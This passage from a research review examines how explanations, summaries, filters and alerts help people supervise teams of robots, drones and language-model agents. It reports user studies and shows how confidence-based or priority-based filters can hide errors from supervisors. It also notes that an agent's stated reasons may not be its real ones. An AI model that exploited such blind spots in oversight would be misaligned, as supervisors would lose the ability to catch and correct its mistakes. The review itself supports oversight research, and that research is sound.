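is true, where ◊ means "eventually" and each *τ* is a task with its assigned robots. In words, there must be some chance that the robots complete the first task, later the second, and later still the third. If the graph contains no such route, the software runs the robots again from promising states in case it missed one. If it still finds none, it explains the first failure, corrects that part of the plan and checks again until the plan works.

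For example, a user might want robots 1 and 2 to remove the obstacle, then robot 1 to rescue the victim alone, and then robots 2 and 3 to fight the fire. The software reports that this plan fails because the robots have to put out the fire before they can remove the obstacle, and because robot 1 needs robot 3's help with the victim.

Both methods are designed for a single policy that sees the whole situation. *Explaining Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Boggess, Kraus and Feng, 2026) covers robots that each act on what they can see nearby and have no shared clock. Suppose robot 1 completes task A and then joins robot 2 to complete task C, while robot 3 completes task B alone. The records show that A came before C, but not whether B did. The software therefore draws an arrow from A to C and leaves B unconnected. If a user asks when robots 1 and 2 complete C, the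 software answers that A must be complete and that B *may* need to be.

These "may" conditions accurately reflect what the records leave uncertain, but they can make an explanation useless. In a simulated warehouse with 4 robots and 19 tasks, the explanations for "when" questions contained 153 uncertain conditions and no certain ones.

### How well people used the explanations

Boggess and colleagues tested all three methods in an online survey that asked participants, recruited through university mailing lists, questions about the robots. Each person used both the new method and a simpler baseline, and rated both on seven scales: understanding, satisfaction, detail, completeness, usefulness for answering the questions, reliability and trust.

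| New method | Baseline | Participants | Correct answers: new / baseline | Scales with significantly higher ratings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task chart (2022) | Animation of the same route | 116 | 1.8 / 0.9 of 2 | Completeness only |
| Answers to questions (2022) | Answers without the cooperation filter | 116 | 5.2 / 2.3 of 6 | All seven |
| Reasons why a plan fails (2023) | Reason for the first failure only | 88 | 3.1 / 0.6 of 4 | Four of seven |
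| Task-order diagrams (2026) | A separate graph for each robot | 20 | 4.25 / 3.1 of 6 | Completeness only |
| Answers with "may" conditions (2026) | Merged answers from separate robots | 21 | Significantly more for each type of question | All seven |

People did better with the new method in every comparison, but often did not rate it higher. In 2022, they answered twice as many questions correctly with the chart as with the animation, yet rated the animation at least as highly for understanding, reliability and trust. As with RoboLeader's messages, ratings were a poor guide to which display worked better. This supports Gyevnar and Towers' argument that researchers should not judge explanations by ratings alone.

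The gains in accuracy are harder to interpret because the baselines often lacked information needed to answer the questions. In the examples published in 2022, the "when" and "why not" questions offered yes or no, while the "what" question offered five actions and "I don't know". If all the questions followed this format, someone who guessed would get about 2.4 of 6 right. People given the baseline explanations scored 2.3, which suggests that those explanations were almost no help.

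The 2023 baseline may even have misled people. In one example, participants read why a plan failed and then decided whether a revised plan would work. The revised plan put the tasks in the right order but still had robot 1 rescuing the victim alone. The full explanation included robot 1's need for help. The baseline gave only the order, so a participant could reasonably conclude that the revised plan would work. Boggess and colleagues acknowledge that nobody could answer this question correctly from the baseline. Guessing yes or no would average 2 out of 4, but people with the baseline scored 0.6.

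In the 2026 study, people could work out some of the cooperation by comparing the robots' separate graphs, and the difference was smaller. This was probably a fairer test of the format, though it had only 20 participants. A better baseline would give people the same facts about cooperation in a plain list. If people still answered more questions correctly with the generated explanations, the improvement would come from how the explanations select and word the information.

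The studies therefore show that people can read these explanations and apply them to a new case. They are weaker evidence that supervisors can correctly say why the agents acted, because participants chose from prepared answers with the explanation in front of them, whereas a supervisor may have to give the reason from memory while the team is still moving. The studies also cannot show whether the chart of targets and who worked together helps more than the answers about conditions, which show something closer to reasoning, because participants answered different questions with each.

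### When the displayed reason is not the real one

All three methods of explaining a team's policy summarise what it does without examining how it makes decisions. They can therefore work with many learning algorithms, but a rule that fits the robots' behaviour may not be the reason for it.

For example, the statement that robots must put out the fire before they remove the obstacle could mean that the fire physically blocks the way, or that the robots learned to deal with it first because this usually earned more reward. The graph would look the same in both cases, since it contains only what the robots did. A supervisor needs to know which is true because they could order the robots to change the sequence if it is only a habit, but not if the robots would have to drive through a fire.

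Other methods train a simpler model to imitate the agent, then use that model to explain the agent's actions. Madumal and colleagues did this because their earlier explanations showed why an action was a good idea, but not why the agent had chosen it. They trained a decision tree, a series of questions that leads to an action, on records of the agent's choices. Across six test problems, the tree predicted between 68 and 97 per cent of the agent's actions, with the highest figure for StarCraft II. In *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models* (2025), decision trees trained on two types of search-and-rescue behaviour were 78 and 75 per cent accurate.

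When the decision tree predicts a different action from the one the agent took, it cannot supply the agent's reason. Even when the prediction is correct, the reason given by the tree can be wrong. Suppose a drone flies home because it has been in the air for 25 minutes, by which time its battery has usually fallen to 20 per cent. A tree could correctly predict nearly every return from the battery level. But on a cold day, when the battery drains faster, a supervisor relying on the tree would wrongly expect the drone to come home early. Researchers could find such mistakes by varying the battery level and the flight time separately. The reasons that language models give for their own actions may be wrong in the same way.

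Inferring an agent's goal from its behaviour is also difficult because the agent's choices are not the only thing that makes an outcome likely. The method that Montese builds on measures an agent's intention to do something by the probability that it will do it, but the environment can raise this probability too. A drone that starts next to a charging pad may be very likely to land on it, even if charging is not a priority. Montese therefore proposes comparing the measured probability with the highest the agent could achieve if it chose every action for that purpose. If a drone has a 60 per cent chance of reaching the pad but could have raised this to 95 per cent, it is probably pursuing something else as well.

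### Whether explanations help people predict and cooperate

Madumal and colleagues also tested whether opportunity chains help people anticipate an agent's behaviour. Ninety participants saw three StarCraft II scenarios, one with no explanation, one with an explanation that gave causes, and one with an explanation that also gave the later action that the current action would make possible. In two scenarios, participants predicted the agent's next action, and in the other they chose their own next action to help the agent build something.

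| Scenario | No explanation | Causes | Causes and later action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacking an enemy | 38% | 50–53% | 60% |
| Rescuing a lost unit | 62% | 71% | 80% |
| Building together | 46% | 50% | 81% |

(The figures are shares of correct answers. The paper gives both 50 and 53 per cent for one of them.)

The fullest explanation was significantly better than no explanation in all three scenarios, but it was significantly better than an explanation of causes alone only when people were building with the agent. People working with an agent probably benefit most from knowing what it will do later, because they can prepare for it. This is good evidence that explanations can improve prediction, though it covers only one agent at a time.

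Participants also had to write down why they made each prediction. Madumal and colleagues used these answers to exclude people who wrote nonsense or only a word or two. If they had compared the answers with the agent's true reasons, they could have measured justification accuracy in the same experiment.

Better understanding may not improve the team's results. In *Explanation in Human-Agent Teamwork*, Harbers, Bradshaw and colleagues (2012) had 16 people each work with one software agent to deliver six coloured blocks in a set order. The two partners searched separate rooms and could not see each other, so they coordinated through messages. In one session, the agent reported what it saw and did, such as going to a certain room. In the other, it also gave its purpose, such as looking for an orange block. The agent chose its actions based on explicit goals, so these explanations matched its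 real reasons.

The teams took an average of 596 seconds with explanations and 593 without. People rated their understanding of what the agent was doing significantly higher with explanations (6.1 against 5.1 out of 7), but their understanding of why it was doing it was not significantly higher (5.9 against 5.7). Fifteen of the 16 people found the amount of information about right with explanations, while ten found it too little without them.

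Harbers and colleagues doubt that more participants would have revealed a difference in speed, because the averages were close. However, completion times varied by around 100 seconds from person to person, so an experiment of this size could easily have missed explanations speeding people up or slowing them down by a minute. The researchers suggest several reasons why explanations might not have helped. Reading them takes time, which could cancel out any gain from better coordination. Luck in finding blocks and confusion between similar colours also affected the times. The explanations covered only the agent's immediate goal, and information about its strategy might have been more useful.

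The most convincing suggestion from Harbers and colleagues is that people hardly needed the explanations. In most situations people could work out the agent's purpose from its actions, and several correctly assumed from the start that it would cooperate. The researchers propose repeating the experiment with a less capable agent, such as a colour-blind one, to see whether explanations help people adapt more quickly to its limitations.

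## Choosing what to display and when: summaries, filters and alerts

One reason Harbers and colleagues gave for their teams' failure to speed up was that people had to spend time reading the explanations. With several agents, that cost multiplies. If *n* agents each produce *r* explanations a minute, and the supervisor needs *t* seconds to read and check each one, explanations take up a share

*L* = *nrt* / 60

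of the supervisor's time. Suppose each drone in the search changes its behaviour once a minute and the supervisor needs ten seconds to read the explanation and glance at the video. With four drones, this takes 40 seconds of every minute (*L* = 0.67). With eight drones it would take 80 seconds, so the supervisor would fall further behind every minute.

*The Quest of Parsimonious XAI* (Mualla, Tchappi and colleagues, 2021) describes a 95-second sequence in a delivery simulation with 10 drones, 27 packages and 9 abnormal situations, such as a damaged package. If the drones announced each pickup and each delivery and explained each abnormal situation, using messages like the paper's examples (7, 9 and 19 words respectively), the supervisor would have 603 words to read. At an assumed four words a second, that would take 151 seconds. Reading only the explanations of abnormal situations would take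 43 seconds, nearly half the length of the sequence.

Even when the average load is low, supervisors may not have time to read each explanation as it appears, because events can cluster. Two explanations that each take ten seconds to read fill less than a quarter of a 90-second mission, but if they appear together, the supervisor has to read one before the other.

Explanations also reduce the number of robots one person can manage. The fan-out model estimates this number from how long a robot can go without attention and how long each interaction takes. If a robot can be left alone for 40 seconds and then needs 10 seconds of attention, one person can manage five robots. If reading an explanation adds 10 seconds to each interaction, the number falls to three. Even these estimates are optimistic, because they leave out the time robots spend waiting for a busy operator. *Show Me What's Wrong*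 (Bahodi, van Berkel and colleagues, 2024) reports that when later researchers included this waiting time, the estimated number of vehicles fell by 36 to 67 per cent.

### Short and detailed explanations of drone behaviour

Agrawal and Cleland-Huang encountered this problem when they showed recordings of simulated search missions to 26 students on a drone software course. Their first interface opened a detailed box for every event, including the changes to the drone's flight. When several events happened at once, 83 per cent of the students could not understand or check them all. The researchers then made four changes:

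- A short label beside each drone on the map paired the event with the drone's response.
- The explanation box included the video frames behind the decision, so that people could check it without looking elsewhere.
- The box appeared only when the drone's confidence in its decision was below a threshold. Otherwise, a coloured border showed that the drone was acting on its own.
- A blinking icon marked a drone that needed manual control.

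The researchers tested the new interface on 78 crowd workers and seven people with drone experience. Each crowd worker watched one of five videos lasting about 90 seconds, while those with drone experience watched all five. The researchers stopped each video after a drone had explained its behaviour, then asked participants what was happening.

In two of the videos, one drone reported mist while another reported a person. Among crowd workers who saw only short explanations, 64 per cent understood both events and the drones' responses, compared with 48 per cent of those who saw detailed ones. This is modest evidence for short explanations. Each video had only about 16 crowd workers on average, so a few people could account for the difference, and the researchers report no statistical test of it. They also state that only 25 per cent of those who saw detailed explanations noticed that a drone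 had switched from searching to tracking, which is hard to reconcile with 48 per cent having understood both responses.

People also checked less when more was happening. When there was one event, more than 80 per cent of crowd workers looked at the drone's video or said they wanted to. In the two videos with mist and a person, only about 20 per cent looked at the video from both drones.

Errors were hard to catch even with a single event. Crowd workers answered 62.5 per cent of questions about the mission correctly when the drone was right, but 23 per cent when it mistook an object for a person. Five of the seven experts also accepted this false report. Agrawal and Cleland-Huang conclude that explanations worsened automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's decision despite evidence against it. Their study cannot establish this, because every video included some explanation. The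 video may also have contributed to the errors, since the crowd workers' most common complaint about this mission was that objects on screen were hard to recognise.

The researchers recommend shortening explanations when several drones act at once and giving the most detail about decisions that are uncertain or could endanger the mission. They also suggest limiting each explanation to four facts, because participants correctly reported about four details on average. Participants were answering from memory after the video stopped, so a supervisor who can still see the screen may be able to use more.

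Their most useful recommendation is to direct the supervisor to evidence, such as the video, rather than just show a confidence score. This fits the Recommender experiment in which a general confidence rating did not make people more accurate.

### Trading understanding against workload

Shortening an explanation means deciding which details a person can do without. Sanneman, Tucker and Shah (2023), in *An Information Bottleneck Characterization of the Understanding-Workload Tradeoff in Human-Centered Explainable AI*, approach this decision mathematically. The information bottleneck is a method for finding the summary *Z* that maximises

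*I*(*Y*;*Z*) − *β* *I*(*X*;*Z*).

Here *X* is the full detail and *Y* is what the person needs to know. *I*(*Y*;*Z*) is the summary's informativeness, or how many bits it provides about *Y*. (One bit answers a yes-or-no question whose answers are equally likely.) *I*(*X*;*Z*) is its complexity, or how many bits of the original detail it keeps. *β* is the penalty for each bit of complexity, so a higher *β* favours a coarser summary.

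Suppose a drone is either searching or following someone, and either working or faulty, with all four combinations equally likely. The supervisor only needs to know whether it is faulty.

| Display | Complexity | Informativeness | Score at *β* = 0.2 | Score at *β* = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task and condition | 2 bits | 1 bit | 0.6 | −1.4 |
| Condition only | 1 bit | 1 bit | 0.8 | −0.2 |
| Task only | 1 bit | 0 bits | −0.2 | −1.2 |
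| Nothing | 0 bits | 0 bits | 0 | 0 |

With the lower penalty on complexity, the best display shows only whether the drone is faulty. With the higher penalty, even that display adds too much complexity for the benefit it gives, so the best display is blank. Showing only the drone's task is just as complex as showing only whether it is faulty, but doesn't help the supervisor at all.

Sanneman and colleagues tested whether these quantities predict how people respond to explanations. They replaced informativeness with distortion because some errors are worse than others. Distortion is the average squared error when predicting *Y* from the summary. They expected understanding to fall as distortion rose, and workload to rise with complexity.

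The explanations described a reward function, which gives the value an agent receives in each situation. In one experiment, 51 people saw a grid of 25 squares, each worth between −1 and 1. A heat map combined the squares into one to eight regions. Some maps grouped squares of similar value. Others grouped squares by position, and these maps could be just as complex but told people less about the rewards. Participants ranked features by their importance to the reward, chose the best route through the grid and rated their workload. In a similar experiment, 47 people learned the value of colours. Each experiment used one reward function that varied smoothly and one that did not.

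The results below are rank correlations, which run from −1 to 1:

| Relationship | Smooth grid | Random grid | Smooth colours | Uneven colours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distortion and correct ranking | −0.97 | −0.83 | −0.47 | −0.40 |
| Distortion and quality of route | −0.63 | −0.68 | Not significant | Not significant |
| Complexity and workload | 0.23 (not significant) | 0.53 | 0.24 (not significant) | 0.18 (not significant) |

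Lower distortion was consistently associated with better rankings. The link between complexity and workload was weaker, although it was significant in both experiments once the researchers combined the two rewards and accounted for differences between people. Less distortion did not lead to better routes in the colour task, possibly because the heat map was separate from the grid where people chose their route, so they had to transfer what they learned from one to the other.

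Sanneman and colleagues suggest that a designer could decide how much workload is acceptable, find the level of complexity that produces it, and choose the summary with the least distortion at that level. This is a sensible way to compare summaries, but the experiments only tested explanations of one fixed reward function, and participants had no time limit. The designer also has to know in advance what the supervisor will need. In the example, the best display would show that drone 2 was working properly while it followed a ball.

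### Filtering explanations from a team

Mualla and colleagues designed HAExA, a system that puts an assistant program between the drones and the supervisor. The drones send their explanations to the assistant, which can correct, combine, shorten or discard them.

In an earlier experiment, reported in *Human-agent Explainability*, Mualla, Tchappi and colleagues showed 27 students simulated drone deliveries. Eleven students received no explanations, eight received every explanation, and eight received only those the drones had given a high enough priority. Students who received explanations rated their understanding at a median of 4 out of 5, compared with 3 for those who received none.

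After a busy sequence with ten drones, students who had received every explanation were more likely to say that there was too much detail than those who had received filtered explanations (3.5 against 2.5). But they also tended to agree more strongly that watching the simulation once was enough to understand it (4 against 3, just short of statistical significance). Filtering therefore reduced the feeling of having too much detail, but these results don't support the researchers' conclusion that it improves understanding when there is too much detail.

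The 2021 experiment compared three ways of presenting explanations, with 30 people in each group. The first group had a filter with a fixed priority threshold. The second had an adaptive filter, which became stricter as the number of explanations grew. The third had the adaptive filter and contrastive explanations, which compare what a drone is doing with what it had planned. For example, a drone might report that it is heading for package 2 instead of package 1 because another drone has already delivered package 1.

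| Average rating (1 to 5) | Fixed filter | Adaptive filter | Adaptive filter with contrasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten drones were not overwhelming | 1.67 | 2.33 | 2.63 |
| Watching once was enough to understand | 2.87 | 3.47 | 4.00 |
| Own understanding of the simulation | 3.23 | 3.77 | 4.23 |

Adaptive filtering with contrasts was significantly better than the fixed filter on all three of these questions and on three similar ones. Adaptive filtering alone was significantly better on only three of the six. Adding contrasts to the adaptive filter made no significant difference, so the experiment supports using the two together but does not show how much the contrasts contribute. Trust did not differ clearly between the groups.

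Even the most successful group gave an average rating below the midpoint when asked whether ten drones were manageable. Filtering reduced the overload but did not remove it. As with the explanations of robot policies, people's ratings may not match how well they understood.

Another weakness of the adaptive filter is that, when explanations become numerous, it can remove the comparison from contrastive ones and leave only the new action. A drone that has abandoned package 1 would then report only that it was heading for package 2. The supervisor would lose the reason for the change when many drones were reporting at once, which may be when that reason is hardest to work out without help.

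### Alerts when a robot goes wrong

An alert requires less reading than an explanation because it only shows where to look, and the supervisor must then find out what is wrong. Bahodi and colleagues tested alerts with 21 people, mostly students, who monitored simulated robots following paths across a map. Every five seconds, one robot began to veer off its path. After six seconds, it either corrected itself or stopped, unless the participant had already redirected it.

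Participants supervised three or six robots, with and without alerts, in sessions of two and a half minutes. The map always showed when a robot went off course. With alerts, an orange icon also appeared beside the robot's name in a list. The total number of faults was about the same with three robots as with six, so adding robots only gave people more to monitor.

The alerts clearly helped people supervising six robots. The median number of robots that stopped was zero with alerts and two without, and people redirected robots that had gone off course about two seconds sooner. With three robots, people reacted about one second sooner with alerts, but the number of robots that stopped did not differ significantly, probably because people can watch three paths well enough without help.

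Alerts had a smaller effect on the overall score. Participants earned ten points for each second that a robot stayed on its path, so six robots could earn at most 9,000. Alerts raised the total by an average of 172 points, or about 2 per cent of the maximum. In a real mission, two seconds could matter far more if a robot was heading towards a person.

More than half of the participants said that when alerts were available, they used the map mainly to redirect robots and no longer to monitor them. One described losing sight of the other robots while responding to one alert after another. Bahodi and colleagues argue that this could harm situation awareness, but they based this on interviews and did not test what participants knew about the robots.

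In this experiment, participants had good reason to watch the list, because it marked every robot that went off course. The same habit would be risky if the alerts missed some faults. Several participants suggested putting the alerts on the map, which would save them from looking back and forth and might help them keep an overview.

### Grouping agents and recommending actions

Hierarchical summaries, which expand to show more detail, also reduce how much a supervisor has to read. A supervisor of 100 drones in ten groups of ten could read one line per group, then open only the group that needed attention and read one line per drone, for a total of 20 lines instead of 100. Summaries of language-model agents' traces can save reading in the same way. The saving depends on the top-level summary showing which part to open.

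HAExA's design allows drones to form groups by location, ability or role. The assistant receives reports from every group, so it can detect problems that no single drone could, such as conflicting information from two drones. The evidence for this arrangement is limited because the experiments used only one group of at most ten drones. Roundtree and colleagues' results with group symbols are better evidence for displaying groups, but those results do not cover summaries of explanations.

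An advising agent goes further and tells the supervisor which action to take. *Advising Agent for Supporting Human-Multi-Drone Team Collaboration* describes one for search and rescue. Before the mission, the software learns from a few recordings of people controlling the drones:

1. It estimates how long the operator takes to perform each action.
2. It varies the recorded actions slightly and simulates what would happen, producing many new examples from each recording.
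3. If these examples resemble the real ones closely enough, it trains a model to predict the long-term value of an action.

During the mission, the agent lists the currently possible actions, predicts the value of each and shows the operator the best few. Without it, an operator might have to compare every drone's position, battery and search area to decide which one to move. The researchers report that teams performed significantly better with the agent than without it. But the extra actions operators took with the agent came mostly from its specific suggestions, so the advice may save effort without helping the operator to recognise a bad suggestion.

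Other messages can also distract operators from the agent's advice. In a preliminary experiment, the drones' alerts and the agent's advice appeared in separate tabs. Operators felt pressed to deal with the many alerts and often missed important advice. The designers then put both kinds of message in one list and distinguished them by colour.

### Information before, during and after a mission

Christopher Miller, a human factors researcher, argues that a system can provide some transparency before or after a mission, so a supervisor does not have to learn everything while the agents are working.

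Before the search, for example, the supervisor could spend a minute learning that a drone follows anything its software rates as probably a person. The word "following" beside drone 2 would then be enough to remind the supervisor of the rule. If the drones start following something 12 times during the mission, reading a ten-second explanation each time would take two minutes. After the mission, the supervisor could replay the pursuit of the ball, see which features misled the software and decide whether to change its threshold.

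Neither training nor later review can replace all the information shown during the mission. Training can teach the supervisor that drones sometimes mistake objects for people, but not that drone 2 is doing so now. A later review can prevent the next mistake but cannot recover the time drone 2 has already lost. During the mission, the display should therefore concentrate on current facts the supervisor can still act on.

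Another way to save time is to explain only surprising decisions. Luebbers and colleagues propose a method by which robots that advise human teammates justify a decision only when it differs from what the person expects. For example, if the supervisor expects drone 4 to continue north, the display explains the drone's course only if it does something else, such as turning east to cover drone 3's sector.

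HAExA uses a simpler rule based on changes in the drone's own beliefs and plans. If *B* is the set of things a drone now believes and *B*(old) is the set it believed before, the change is

Δ*B* = (*B* \ *B*(old)) ∪ (*B*(old) \ *B*),

which contains every belief the drone has gained or lost. The drone sends an explanation when the number of changes exceeds a threshold, or when its intentions change enough by the same calculation. Suppose it believed that package 1 was waiting and now believes that another drone has delivered it. It has lost one belief and gained another, so Δ*B* contains two items.

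The supervisor's expectations can differ from the drone's plans. A supervisor who watched the other drone deliver package 1 does not need to read about it. One who wrongly thinks the drone is heading for package 5 may need an explanation even though the drone's plan has not changed. A method based on expectations can handle both cases only if the software correctly estimates what the supervisor knows.

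### Errors that a filter hides

Every filter depends on a rule about what matters, and an error that the rule does not recognise stays hidden.

| What triggers the display | Example of an error that stays hidden |
|---|---|
| The drone has low confidence in its decision | It confidently reports mist on a clear day |
| The drone gives its explanation a high priority | It treats serious damage as a minor fault |
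| The drone's beliefs or plans change | It carries on when it should have changed its plan |
| The robot leaves its path | It follows the wrong path exactly |
| The decision would surprise the supervisor | The drone and the supervisor make the same mistake |
| The action is among the few with the highest predicted value | The model undervalues the best action |

In Agrawal and Cleland-Huang's test, the drone that falsely reported mist had high confidence, so the interface withheld the detailed explanation, and only two of the seven experts noticed the mistake. By contrast, when a drone recognised its own mechanical failure and asked for help, six of the seven noticed and said they would take control. Showing everything is not a reliable remedy either. In the similar video with detailed explanations, crowd workers answered even fewer questions about the mission correctly (32 per cent against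 39.5 per cent).

The search-and-rescue system with the advising agent also filters possible sightings. If the software's confidence in a sighting exceeds a high threshold, the drone stops and alerts the operator. If it exceeds only a lower threshold, the drone looks more closely and sends an alert that expires after a while. If the closer look does not raise the software's confidence enough, the drone dismisses the sighting. Raising the thresholds would spare the operator many pictures of rocks and tree limbs, but it could keep the operator from seeing a person lying partly under a tree.

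A filter improves oversight overall only if it shows the supervisor more of the errors than they would find without it. Suppose the drones take 60 actions, 12 of them wrong, and the supervisor has time to check 20. A random 20 would include 4 wrong actions on average. If the filter selects the 20 actions in which the drones have least confidence, and 8 of these are wrong, the supervisor can catch twice as many errors. But if the drones are usually confident when they are wrong, the selection might contain only 2 errors, and the supervisor would do better checking at random.

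A supervisor could guard against this by checking the 15 actions with the lowest confidence and 5 chosen at random from the rest. The random checks would find few errors, but even one or two errors among those five would mean the filter was probably missing many more.

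## Teams of language-model agents: plans, traces and who did what

Language-model agents produce text as they work, and a team of them can produce far more than anyone will read. Much of this text looks like an explanation. If an agent writes that it is opening a museum's website because it needs official prices, the supervisor gets a reason for the action without asking. How much this helps depends on whether the supervisor can find errors in the text and whether the stated reasons are the real ones.

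### How such a team works

In a common arrangement, an orchestrating agent sits between the user and several specialised agents. A request goes through these steps:

1. The orchestrating agent turns the request into a plan.
2. It gives each part of the plan to an agent with suitable instructions and tools, such as a web browser or a program that runs code.
3. That agent works in a loop. Its language model writes some reasoning and chooses an action, a tool carries out the action, and the result goes back to the model.
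4. The agent sends its findings to the orchestrating agent, which may revise the plan or ask for more work.
5. The orchestrating agent combines the findings into an answer.

Duan, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *When to Intervene?*, write an agent's trace after *t* steps as

*τ* = (*o*₀, *r*₁, *a*₁, *o*₁, …, *r*ₜ, *a*ₜ, *o*ₜ),

where *o*₀ is what the agent observes at the start, and each step adds its recorded reasoning *r*, its action *a* and the observation *o* that follows. The agent chooses its next action from its goal and this whole record. In a team, each agent has a trace of its own, and what one agent reports becomes part of what the next one works from. A guess by one agent can therefore reach another as a fact.

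For example, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, used a question about how much a family of four would save by buying annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium instead of day tickets. Suppose a team divides this up so that one agent finds the prices and another does the arithmetic. The first agent cannot find the child's ticket price and estimates it. The second agent calculates correctly, and the answer is wrong. An interface could show the supervisor several things:

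| Display | What it shows | In the aquarium example | What the supervisor could miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan | The intended steps | Find the prices, then compare the totals | The agent did not find all the prices |
| Trace | All reasoning, actions and results in order | The line where the agent estimates the price | That line, among many others |
| Summary | A short account of the work | "Compared ticket and pass prices" | The estimate, if the summary omits it |
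| Evidence | Screenshots, quotations or links | A screenshot of the adult price | Nothing supports the child's price |
| Contributor | Which agent supplied which part | Prices from one agent, totals from another | Whether either agent was right |

### What builders want to see

The 13 people interviewed for *So There's a Catch-22 Here* had all built agent teams at one large technology company and used them in their work. Their answers suggest that three audiences need different displays. Developers want full detail to isolate faults. One developer wanted to know what information each agent had at every moment, because corrupted information could spoil its decisions. Users need a summary and a clear statement of the system's limits. Auditors need a record of how the agents used data and arrived at an answer. These needs can conflict, because full detail may overwhelm users and a summary may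 leave out what auditors need.

The interviews also show why a good record may be missing when someone needs it. One builder said developers usually start thinking about transparency when something goes wrong. Another described the catch-22 of the title, in which customers first want proof that the system works and ask for transparency only after they have begun to rely on it. Nobody can reconstruct a failure from messages the system did not save, so designers have to decide what to record before there is much demand for transparency.

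Finding a fault is hard even with a full record. For *Interactive Debugging and Steering of Multi-Agent AI Systems*, Epperson, Bansal and colleagues (2025) interviewed five developers, who had difficulty locating errors in long conversations between agents. The researchers built a tool for browsing the messages and testing corrections. *DiLLS* (Sheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) instead summarises the team's behaviour in layers. Developers first see the overall plan and its progress, and can open individual actions as needed.

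*XAgen* (Wang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) combines a visual log with a language model that looks for errors. In the study, eight participants found failures more easily and could attribute them to particular agents or steps. This is encouraging, but eight people are too few to show how large the benefit is. Like any filter, the language model can also leave errors hidden.

A supervisor can also act earlier, by changing the plan. *How to Steer Your Multi-Agent System* (2026) classifies such changes by whether the person describes them in words or edits the plan's structure directly, whether they affect the whole plan or one part of it, and whether they concern goals or details. In the aquarium example, an instruction to use only published prices and report any that were missing would have prevented the estimate, but it is hard to know in advance that a plan needs such an instruction.

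### How people check an agent's work

Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues ran three studies of how people look for errors, each with 12 employees of a large technology company. All three used Magentic-UI, an interface to an agent that can browse the web, run code, and handle files. Users can edit the agent's plan, take over the browser, and approve or refuse actions that the agent cannot undo. The interface shows the plan, a description of every action, summaries of groups of actions, and screenshots.

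In the first study, participants ran three tasks at the same time and could correct the agent as it worked. The results count as wrong only if the person and the agent together failed to get them right:

| Task | Completed attempts | Wrong results |
|---|---|---|
| Add a Hawaiian pizza to an online order | 9 | 1 |
| List every tuna appetiser on a recipe website | 10 | 5 |
| Compare aquarium passes with day tickets | 12 | 10 |

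The most common problem in the aquarium task, shown in the example above, was that the agent could not find the price of a youth ticket and estimated it instead. This happened in six attempts. Three of the six participants noticed, but none of those three got the right answer. The agent also assumed that the family did not live in Washington State, where residents pay a different price. Only two participants noticed this, one because Magentic-UI had asked about it and the other because they happened to be watching at the right moment.

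Many participants looked mainly at the final answer and opened the trace only if something seemed wrong. This catches an absurd total but not an estimated ticket price, which looks just like a real one. Participants also found the trace long and repetitive, especially when they came back to it after doing something else. Some had doubts but did not pursue them. One, for example, saw that the agent was not using the official website but trusted it anyway.

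It was not always clear what counted as an error. One participant got five of the six relevant recipes, noticed that one was missing, and considered the result good enough. Others changed what they wanted after seeing the first results. A supervisor's judgement is therefore necessary even when the agent has followed its instructions exactly, because the instructions may no longer match what the person wants.

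### Three ways to summarise a trace

The second study tested three shorter displays, which the researchers made by hand:

- The flowchart showed the agent's main actions and their order.
- The citation display was a written answer with a brief justification. Clicking on an underlined phrase opened the screenshot that supported it.
- The specification listed the requirements that a correct answer had to meet, with a tick beside each one that the agent had met. It also listed the agent's assumptions, such as that a museum member would bring no guests.

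Participants judged finished answers that the agent had produced with GPT-4o, a model much older than those now in use. Each display came with three questions, and the agent had answered two of them incorrectly. The full trace was always available.

| | Flowchart | Citation | Specification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers judged properly | 9 of 23 | 12 of 23 | 15 of 23 |
| Right answers judged properly | 11 of 12 | 10 of 12 | 12 of 12 |
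| Average time per answer | 391 seconds | 390 seconds | 525 seconds |
| Average preference (1 is best of 4) | 2.75 | 2.17 | 2.08 |

(The counts follow from the published percentages. For some questions, the researchers also accepted "insufficient information" as a proper judgement.)

The differences between displays are suggestive at best, because each display was tested with different questions, some of which may have been harder. Participants' explanations are more informative. When they accepted a wrong answer, they often said the agent had gone about the task sensibly. One wrote, "I think the overall process looks quite reasonable." A flowchart encourages this kind of check, because participants can compare the agent's steps with the ones they would have taken. But the errors were in how the agent carried out the steps, which a flowchart does not show.

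Evidence could mislead people in a similar way. Some participants accepted a wrong answer because every point they could think of had a screenshot, although they did not always look at all the screenshots. The specification helped because it could show that the agent had not found something. One participant complained that the other two displays conveyed confidence in a result when there was little reason for it.

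However, participants found it hard to relate the specification's list of requirements to what the agent had done. They went back to the original trace eight times with the specification, four times with the flowchart and twice with the citations. Rechecking the trace probably accounts for some of the extra time, and it may also have helped them find errors.

### A checklist linked to the trace

For the third study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues put the specification and the trace on one screen. Each requirement had a green tick if the agent had met it, a red cross if the answer contradicted it, and a yellow question mark if the agent had not found out whether it was met. Clicking a requirement or an assumption scrolled to the relevant text and screenshot and highlighted them.

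Twelve new participants each judged four answers with this interface and four with the standard trace. Half of the answers were wrong. The agent used GPT-5 this time. Participants had about five minutes per answer and could use a web browser freely.

| | Standard trace | Linked checklist |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers accepted | 22 of 24 | 24 of 24 |
| Wrong answers caught | 13 of 24 | 13 of 24 |
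| All judgements correct | 73% | 77% |
| Average time to catch a wrong answer | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Confidence after accepting a right answer (1 to 7) | 5.05 | 4.71 |
| Confidence after accepting a wrong answer (1 to 7) | 3.64 | 4.82 |

(The counts are worked out from the published percentages and averages.)

People caught the same number of wrong answers with the standard trace and the checklist. The small rise in overall accuracy came entirely from two right answers that people rejected with the standard trace but accepted with the checklist. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues report an effect on accuracy of 0.18 (Hedges' *g*, a difference measured in standard deviations and corrected for small samples) and do not consider it meaningful.

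People who caught an error did so about 40 seconds faster with the checklist (*g* = −0.65). The 95 per cent confidence interval runs from −1.54 to 0.12, so the checklist may have made no difference to speed.

The checklist's effect on confidence is more worrying. With the standard trace, people were less confident when they had accepted a wrong answer than when they had accepted a right one, and they could have used that doubt to decide which answers to recheck. With the checklist, they were about equally confident in both cases. The increase in confidence about wrong answers was large (*g* = 0.85), but its interval starts at 0.01, so the true effect could be very small.

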